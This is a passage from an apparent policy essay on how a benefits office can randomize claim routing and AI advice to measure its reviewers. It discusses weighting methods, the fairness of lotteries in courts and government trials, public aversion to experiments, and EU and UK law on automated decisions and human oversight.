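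*A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) shows that only limiting the probability of each pairing can leave assignments less random than they could be without worsening the matching. Suppose three papers and three equally suitable reviewers belong to one field. With a limit of 50%, the software may give each paper only two possible reviewers, although spreading the probability evenly over all three would match them equally well. The proposed remedy makes each further increase in a pairing's probability add slightly less to the total score, for example by replacing the probability x with x − βx², where β is between 0 and 1. The software then spreads the probability among reviewers who are about equally suitable.

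The loss from random routing appears to be small in practice. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) studied a small workshop and a 2022 artificial intelligence conference with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers. It estimated that randomization reduced the quality of reviews only slightly, though it measured quality by reviewers' own ratings of their expertise and confidence, which is a weak measure. The randomization also made it possible to test other ways of matching without trying them, and the study found that giving more weight to the similarity between a paper and a reviewer's past work would have improved the reviews.

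If the office draws reviewers at random within pools and only the four seniors receive complex claims, it can't learn whether the other 16 reviewers would handle them just as well. It may be reserving a quarter of its complex claims for a senior whose only advantage is longer service.

### Routing a small share at random

The office could instead let managers match most claims and route a random 10% by lot. Suppose that good matching cuts errors by 14% compared with fully random routing. If errors under random routing are 1, errors under full matching are 0.86, and errors under the mixed scheme are:

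0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.874

The office keeps nine-tenths of the benefit of matching. If it would make 500 wrong decisions a month with fully random routing, it would make 430 with full matching and 437 with the mixed scheme, so measuring its reviewers this way adds seven wrong decisions a month. If matching reduced total errors by 3%, the Michigan figure, it would add one or two.

The smaller share makes the measurements less precise, because each reviewer gets 50 randomly routed claims a month instead of 500:

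| Share of claims routed at random | Extra wrong decisions a month if matching cuts errors by 14% | Extra wrong decisions a month if matching cuts errors by 3% | Standard error of one reviewer's approval rate after a month | The same after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 1.5 | 6.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 20% | 14 | 3 | 4.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 35 | 7.5 | 3.1 points | 0.9 points |
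| 100% | 70 | 15 | 2.2 points | 0.6 points |

If the office routes 10% of cases at random, it learns about as much in a year as it would from a month of fully random routing. That seems a good trade-off for a permanent scheme, since nobody needs a new answer every month.

The calculation assumes that the randomly routed claims are typical and that removing them doesn't disturb the matching of the rest. If matching matters mostly for complex claims, as the Peruvian trial suggests, the office could avoid more errors by randomizing only simple claims. But it would then learn nothing about how its reviewers compare on complex claims, where they probably contribute most.

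### Unequal chances and how to correct for them

A third option is to put every claim in the lottery but give the most suitable reviewers a better chance. In an earlier example, four seniors received most of the complex claims, and for that reason alone they overrode the AI six times as often as everyone else. A lottery can produce the same caseloads on average:

| | Chance for each of the 4 seniors | Chance for each of the other 16 |
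|---|---|---|
| Complex claim (2,000 a month) | 20% | 1.25% |
| Simple claim (8,000 a month) | 1.25% | about 5.9% |

Because the office knows these probabilities, it can now undo their effect with a method called inverse-probability weighting. Let π_ij be the probability that claim i goes to reviewer j, let X_i be 1 if the reviewer overrides the AI on that claim and 0 if not, and let N be the total number of claims. The estimate of how often reviewer j would override the AI if she decided every claim is:

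(1/N) × Σ X_i/π_ij

The sum covers only the claims that reviewer j decided. A claim that had a 20% chance of reaching her counts as 1/0.2, or 5 claims, and one that had a 1.25% chance counts as 80.

In a typical month, a senior overrides the AI on 44 of 400 complex claims and 1 of 100 simple claims. Weighting each complex claim by 5 and each simple claim by 80 gives 44 × 5 + 1 × 80 = 300 overrides, or 3% of the 10,000 claims. The same calculation for a reviewer who isn't senior also gives 3%, so the apparent sixfold difference disappears. The seniors still handle most of the complex claims.

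The weights make the result less precise, because a few claims represent many others. The senior's 100 simple claims stand for 8,000. A standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each claim, approximates how many equally weighted claims would be as informative. For the senior it gives 10,000²/(400 × 5² + 100 × 80²), or about 154 claims instead of 500. The standard error of her monthly approval rate rises from about 2.2 to about 4 points.

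Very small probabilities make estimates much less precise. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which studies how to choose texts for people to check, shows that each item adds to the variance of this kind of estimate in proportion to (1 − q)/q, where q is its probability of selection. That factor is 4 for a probability of 20%, 79 for 1.25% and 999 for 0.1%. The office should therefore guarantee every qualified reviewer a minimum chance of selection, perhaps 1%.

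Weighting can't help if a reviewer has no chance of receiving some kinds of claim. Suppose the 16 other reviewers never receive complex claims and override the AI on 1% of simple ones. Their override rate across all claims could be anything from 0.8%, if they would never override the AI on a complex claim, to 20.8%, if they always would. Saveski and colleagues narrow such ranges with assumptions, for example that a reviewer who fits a paper better in every recorded respect writes a review at least as good. A similar assumption may be reasonable here, but the benefits office would be assuming part of what it wants to find out.

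The US tax authority faces the same choice when it selects returns to audit, and has helped researchers test a compromise. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used the authority's random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of selecting returns. One method grouped returns by predicted unpaid tax, drew more often from the groups with high predictions and weighted the results. This method found about as much unpaid tax as the others they tested and gave an unbiased, though less precise, estimate for all taxpayers.

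Selecting only the returns with the highest predictions and letting a model estimate the rest produced substantially biased estimates. Selecting even a small share at random greatly reduced the bias. This research is about choosing cases rather than reviewers, but it is good evidence that an organization can pursue its main goal and still randomize enough to measure its performance.

The correction works only if the office actually used the recorded probabilities, and official case lotteries often depart from their rules. A manager who quietly moves ten awkward claims to a favorite reviewer changes those claims' assignment probabilities in a way that nobody can reconstruct.

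### Improving the match without losing the measurement

An office that uses random routing to learn which cases each person handles well will want to assign cases accordingly. Baron and colleagues concluded that this need not destroy the comparisons that made it possible. Under their reform, some investigators receive more high-risk cases than others, but which high-risk families each one gets still depends on when the reports arrive. Researchers can therefore keep comparing investigators within each type of case, as long as everyone receives at least a few cases of both types. If someone would otherwise receive none of one type, the agency can add a little extra randomness. New investigators can start on the ordinary rotation until there is enough data to judge what they do well.

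The benefits office could also test its managers' judgment directly. For each complex claim, a manager would name the reviewer she thinks best before the computer assigns one. The computer would follow her choice on a random 90% of these claims and draw at random from all the qualified reviewers on the rest. The difference in errors between the two groups is the matching loss for this office and these managers. The office never learns whether the people it turned away were entitled, but it can still calculate this difference with the same accounting it uses to compare claims with and without AI advice.

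If reviewers drawn at random made mistakes on 10% of complex claims and the managers' choices reduced this to 8.6%, a year of data would be too little to detect the 1.4-point difference, because the margin of error would be about ±2.3 points. If the computer followed the managers on only half of the complex claims, the margin would be about ±1.4 points. An office whose managers are sure they match well could reasonably run this even split for a year, then reduce the random share to 10% if they turn out to be right.

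## Whether it is fair to assign reviewers and AI advice by lot

Suppose the benefits office denies a woman's claim, and she later learns that a computer picked her reviewer at random and then randomly chose to hide the AI's advice from that reviewer. She might complain that her neighbor, with the same income and papers, was assigned a more generous reviewer and got the money. She might also complain that the office had a better way to decide her claim and didn't use it, or that nobody asked for her consent. These complaints need separate answers because the two random choices affect her in very different ways.

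### Why courts draw judges by lot but punish coin flips

The complaint that similar cases get different outcomes applies most widely to random routing, which covers every claim. If a strict reviewer approves 35% of claims and a lenient one 45%, the outcome of at least 10 claims in 100 depends on which reviewer the computer picks. But the strict reviewer was just as strict before the lottery, when a manager's choice or the order of the mail decided which claims she got.

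Courts have dealt with this problem for decades, but inconsistently. *Randomization in Adjudication* (Samaha, 2009) describes a Michigan family judge, Helen Brown, who had to decide where two children would spend Christmas Eve. She urged the father and the grandparents to agree. When they didn't, she found their arguments equally compelling and flipped a coin. The state's highest court censured her, though she also faced an unrelated charge. Yet American courts routinely choose the judge by lot. One study of immigration judges in New York City found that some granted 5% of asylum claims and others as many as 90%, so the random choice of judge must have decided the outcome for many applicants.

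Samaha is not much persuaded by the argument that deciding a case by coin flip insults people who are owed reasons, while a judge drawn by lot still has to give them. The judge's reasons don't explain why the applicant got that judge, which may have decided the case. Juries also return verdicts without explanation, and supreme courts turn away appeals without giving reasons.

He instead defends the ban on coin flips on practical grounds. Flipping a coin is so easy that careless judges would do it too often, nobody has a workable rule for recognizing a true tie, and the public would lose confidence in the courts. He defends drawing judges by lot separately, arguing that good judges are scarce and can't hear every case, so an equal chance of getting one is a fair way to share them. A lottery also respects the mix of outlooks produced by the politics of judicial appointments, and it lets researchers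 learn how judges behave.

Two of those arguments also apply to the benefits office. The one about appointments doesn't, because reviewers aren't elected or appointed for their views on matters like handwritten forms, so the office has less excuse than a court for tolerating differences between them. If it finds a 10-point gap and spends the next five years measuring it without trying to reduce it, the woman's complaint becomes much stronger than it was at the start.

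Samaha also concedes that lotteries are harder to defend when judges differ in skill rather than outlook, because matching cases to skill would prevent mistakes. Hasday (2000), in *Ending the Reign of Slot Machine Justice*, goes further and argues that random panels in the federal appeals courts make winning depend too much on luck. He would give weight to the parties' rankings of the judges. That makes some sense where both sides have lawyers who know the judges, but most benefits claimants have never heard of any of the 20 reviewers and would have no basis for ranking them.

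The courts' double standard matters when choosing between the two versions of an AI-only arm. In the more efficient version, reviewers decide every claim, and a lottery then selects some of the claims where they disagreed with the AI and replaces their decision with the AI's. Chance therefore determines the result after an official has already reached a decision. In the other version, the AI decides a random share of claims without review, so the lottery is over who decides. Courts would find this second version much easier to accept if they treated the office as they treat themselves, although both versions would produce about the same decisions on average.

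### Whether anyone gets a worse process

The complaint about a worse process depends on the device. Suppose that advice withholding, an AI-only arm and an audit holdout each cover 500 claims a month. Using the figures from earlier examples, their effects on people who are entitled to benefits would be:

| Device | What changes for the claimant | Effect on entitled claimants in a month |
|---|---|---|
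| Random routing | A draw picks the reviewer | Depends on how well managers were matching |
| Advice withholding | The reviewer works without the AI | About 10 more wrong denials |
| AI-only arm | No person looks at the claim | About 4 lose money that a reviewer would have approved, and 5 or 6 gain |
| Audit holdout | Nothing, unless the office corrects an error | None lose |

In this example, the AI-only arm slightly benefits entitled claimants as a group, but that does not help the four who lose. They would probably see being turned down by a machine, with nobody reading their file, as a different kind of wrong from being assigned a strict reviewer. Withholding advice does more harm in these figures but seems more innocent, because every claimant had an unaided reviewer before the office bought the AI.

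The office can remove most of the harm from both devices. Under advice withholding, reviewers would deny about 52 of the 500 claims although the AI advised approving them. After the computer records those denials, another reviewer could see the advice and reconsider them before anyone writes to the claimants. This second review wouldn't distort the measurement, because the comparison described earlier counts only correct and wrong approvals, and the office would still pay everyone the unaided reviewers approved. That would include about 10 extra payments a month to people who weren't entitled. Reviewers who know about the second review may also become a little careless about denials, so the office would have to watch for that.

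An AI-only arm can also be one-sided, with the AI's approvals going straight through and its denials going to a reviewer as usual. Nobody would lose money unless a person had looked at the claim. The office most needs to know how many of the 200 people whom reviewers deny against the AI's advice each month were entitled, and it would learn that from this arm.

If the arm covered 10% of claims, the office would pay about 410 a month without review, including roughly 20 that a reviewer would have stopped. After a year, the office could estimate how many claims reviewers wrongly deny each month across the whole caseload, to within about 30 either way. The earlier estimate puts that number at about 110, so about 11 of the 20 claims would be valid and the office would pay roughly nine ineligible people a month during the study. The public bears that cost, and some taxpayers would object, but it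 is much easier to defend than wrongly denying a claim.

An audit holdout is the least troubling of the four because it leaves the first decision alone, but it obliges the office to act on the mistakes it finds. If second reviewers disagree with the first on 20% of 500 claims, then in about 50 of those 100 disagreements the first reviewer denied a payment that the second would have approved. If the office only recorded those 50 results as data, it would knowingly leave some people wrongly denied. It should record the second decision for the measurement and then send the claim for an ordinary correction. Although claimants in the holdout would then have a better chance than everyone else of getting a mistake fixed, the others would have little reason to resent this inequality.

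### Testing rules on people without asking them

In *Randomizing Law*, Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011) argue that governments should test laws and regulations by applying them to randomly chosen people, firms or places. They say that theory often supports opposite predictions, and that comparing places that chose different laws is like a drug study in which patients choose between the medicine and the placebo. They would eventually have agencies justify new policies in a "randomization impact statement". Legislators who disagree about the facts could also pass a law whose content depends on the result of a trial, since each side would expect the result to support its view.

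Abramowicz and colleagues argue that legal experiments do not need consent in the way medical treatment does. A doctor needs permission because treatment without it violates the patient's body, but governments change tax rules and speed limits without asking each person. If a government may impose a rule on everyone, they argue, it may impose the same rule on a random half. A follower of Kant might object that this uses people as a means of gathering information. Abramowicz and colleagues reply that a government does the same thing to more people when it imposes an uncertain policy on everyone, partly to see whether it works. They also point out that requiring consent would protect existing law, since hardly anyone would volunteer to test a lower speed limit, though drivers would volunteer to test a higher one.

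The benefits office can apply this argument by asking whether it could properly treat every claimant the way it proposes to treat some. It could have unaided reviewers decide every claim, as it used to. It could also choose every reviewer by lot or check every decision twice. It never asked claimants whether reviewers could use AI, so it would be strange if it needed their permission to stop. But in many places the office could not lawfully let AI alone decide every claim, and there the argument does not support an AI-only arm.

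It also doesn't follow that a rule that would be fair to apply to everyone is fair to apply to a random few. When a bad rule applies to everyone, everyone has a reason to complain, and politicians notice. Justice Robert Jackson argued in a 1949 US Supreme Court opinion that officials are less likely to be arbitrary if they must impose on everyone what they would impose on a minority. If a computer picks five percent of claimants at random, and most of them don't know it, they can't organize against the rule. This is a reason for the office to publish the trial's arms and the chance of being assigned to each, and to have someone outside the office approve them, but not a reason to forbid trials.

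Abramowicz and colleagues also answer the complaint that random assignment treats like cases differently. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to what he called checkerboard statutes, such as a law that made abortion a crime only for women born in even years. A legislature that passed one as a compromise would have to endorse a principle for half of its citizens and reject it for the other half. Abramowicz and colleagues argue that a trial doesn't have this defect, because one principle, the need to learn from the comparison, justifies both arms. That seems right as long as the government is really trying to learn. If a benefits office collects the data and never analyzes them, Dworkin's objection applies.

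American case law is fairly favorable to such trials. In *Aguayo v. Richardson*, a federal appeals court let New York try out work requirements for welfare recipients in only some districts. Judge Henry Friendly wrote that equal protection does not force a state "to do nothing or plunge into statewide action". However, the court temporarily blocked the part of the plan that would have suspended some recipients' benefits while they were still disputing the state's demands. The benefits office could likewise vary how it decides claims while giving everyone the same rights of appeal.

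### How long uncertainty can justify a trial

The usual defense of a medical trial is that informed people don't know which treatment is better, a state that researchers call equipoise. A patient assigned to either treatment therefore gives up nothing that anyone could have identified in advance. Abramowicz and colleagues accept that trials in law also require equipoise. Nobody should run a randomized trial of parachutes, and researchers stop a drug trial early if one treatment is clearly better.

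Uncertainty about whether the advice helps is what justifies the trial, and a successful trial removes that uncertainty. Suppose the office hides the advice on 5% of claims, starts with no opinion about whether advice helps entitled claimants, and sees 2 more correct approvals per 100 claims with advice than without it. If that gap stays the same, the probability that advice really helps them is about 82% after one month, 94% after three and 99.9% after a year. By the second year, the office knows it is denying about 10 entitled people a month who would have been paid if the reviewer had seen the advice. Abramowicz and colleagues cite a legal commentator who criticized the *Aguayo* court for not limiting its approval to the period in which the program's value was uncertain.

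Medicine hasn't fully solved this problem either. Abramowicz and colleagues report that trials routinely don't tell participants which treatment is ahead, because people become less willing to accept random assignment as they see the evidence build up. A public office that withheld the same information would struggle to explain why. For the draw to be fair, the office must also be unsure which arm is better for the claimant. If advice prevents many wrong approvals but causes some wrong denials, the office may not know whether advice does more good than harm overall and still know that it is worse for claimants who are entitled to approval.

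One reply is to decide in advance when to stop withholding advice. The office could check the results every quarter and stop once advice clearly helps. It would need a stricter standard than the usual 5% level, which over four checks gives about a 13% chance of a false positive within the year. Requiring a p-value below about 0.018 at each check brings that chance back to 5%. If the true gain were 2 points, the office would probably stop within nine months.

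The audit holdout leaves no claimant worse off, so it can continue indefinitely after the randomized trial stops. But it can't show how the advice affects outcomes, so the office would lose the more valuable of the two measurements.

The office may become unsure again if the supplier replaces the model, the rules change, or reviewers become so used to the AI that last year's result no longer applies to them. A new trial would then be justified. A manager who wanted to keep running trials forever could treat every minor update as a reason for another, so the office should write down which changes qualify. These might include a new model or a 5-point change in how often second reviewers agree with the AI.

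Giving unaided denials a second look before they take effect is probably the best reply to the fairness objection for a permanent scheme. This removes most of the harm to claimants, so the office no longer has to excuse that harm by pointing to uncertainty about whether the advice is good. It could then keep hiding the advice on 5% of claims even when everyone agrees that the advice is good.

### What surveys show about objections to experiments

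An experiment may be fair and still make people angry. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies, with 5,873 participants, of how common this is. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent deadly infections. Some read that he prints safety steps on doctors' badges, some that he hangs them on posters, and some that he randomly assigns patients to one or the other to see which works better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

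Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in six of seven other areas. In a scenario about the design of autonomous vehicles, 11.5% of people objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to an experiment comparing them. People with more education or scientific knowledge showed the pattern just as strongly. In the four studies where the researchers sorted the written comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had obtained consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone, although nobody had asked for consent to the policy either.

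Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, think that most of this is a statistical mistake. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to a lottery between a dairy dessert and a peanut one, even if none of them dislikes lotteries. The figures from the seven scenarios fit this explanation. In six of them, the share who objected to the experiment was no larger than the sum of the shares who objected to each policy, and in the seventh it was only 0.3 percentage points larger. But the explanation can account for the full sum only if nobody objects to both policies, and some people presumably do.

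Each of the original participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how the same person would rate both policies. They asked 99 new people to rate both, found a correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings, and used it to pair up the original answers. The experiments had an average rating of 3.48, and the lower rating in each pair averaged 3.44, so people seemed to dislike an experiment about as much as the policy in it that they liked less. If the correlation were 0.5, the lower ratings would average 3.51, which is still close to the average for the experiments.

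They did not reanalyze the hospital scenario or another about a doctor who tests two blood pressure drugs, but they criticize both for other reasons. They object that the hospital director who experiments, unlike the one who does not, knowingly leaves out a cheap precaution that might save lives, and that the doctor's experiment may be an illegal trial.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered by having the same people rate both policies and the experiment. Many disapproved of the experiment even though they approved of both policies. Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis (2023) repeated one of the original studies, ran six variations, and concluded that the aversion to experiments is neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*,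 point out that the direct repetition found the aversion again. The variations changed so many things at once, such as asking six questions instead of one, that their mixed results are hard to interpret.

The aversion is probably real in some medical settings and weaker elsewhere than the first study suggested. The most relevant result for the benefits office comes from a version of the drug scenario set in a walk-in clinic. Some doctors prescribe one drug and some the other, and patients see whichever doctor is free, so chance decides the treatment even without an experiment. People still preferred the clinic without the experiment, but the gap was about 30% smaller than in the original scenario, and in a second sample it was small and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). As with judges, people seem to mind chance less when it picks the person who decides.

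These scenarios don't cover a reviewer who works without AI advice or an AI that decides a random share of claims alone. The office could ask its own claimants to rate the usual process, an unaided reviewer, the AI alone, and a lottery among the three. If most people reject the AI alone, as seems likely, explaining the lottery better won't help, because their objection is to the AI deciding alone.

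### What the law allows

Random routing, advice withholding and audit holdouts all leave a person deciding the claim, so rules against automated decisions don't forbid them. Other rules might, such as a statute that reserves certain claims for a particular official. Rules against automated decisions could forbid the AI-only arm, however. In Colorado, state law was one reason the county couldn't let its tool decide which families to investigate.

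In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Without such a law, a benefits office would need claimants' explicit consent for an AI-only arm, and the results from that arm would then cover only volunteers. The one-sided version isn't clearly exempt, because guidance from European data protection authorities treats granting a social benefit, as well as denying it, as a legal effect.

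Under the same guidance, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An office whose reviewers copy the AI could therefore have a legal problem with its ordinary claims, even if it never runs an AI-only arm.

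The United Kingdom loosened its version of Article 22 when it replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what qualifies. Organizations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a British office might run an AI-only arm for housing claims but have much more trouble with disability claims.

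Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. The Act counts systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, but Article 14 doesn't apply to them yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the delay covers Sections 1–3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14.

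Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, although it requires two people to verify some biometric identifications. An AI-only arm might comply if someone competent monitored it and could stop it, but no court has ruled on this. The GDPR would still apply.

None of these rules requires evidence that human review has any effect on decisions. They require a person with the authority, competence and opportunity to change the result, and the benefits office could satisfy that on paper even if its reviewers copied the AI every time. Withholding advice would provide much better evidence of whether their involvement is meaningful. But if it showed that reviewers nearly always give in to the AI, a claimant's lawyer could use that finding to argue that the office's ordinary decisions are unlawful. Until regulators start asking for such results, the office will have an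 incentive not to measure, because it runs less risk of a challenge that way.
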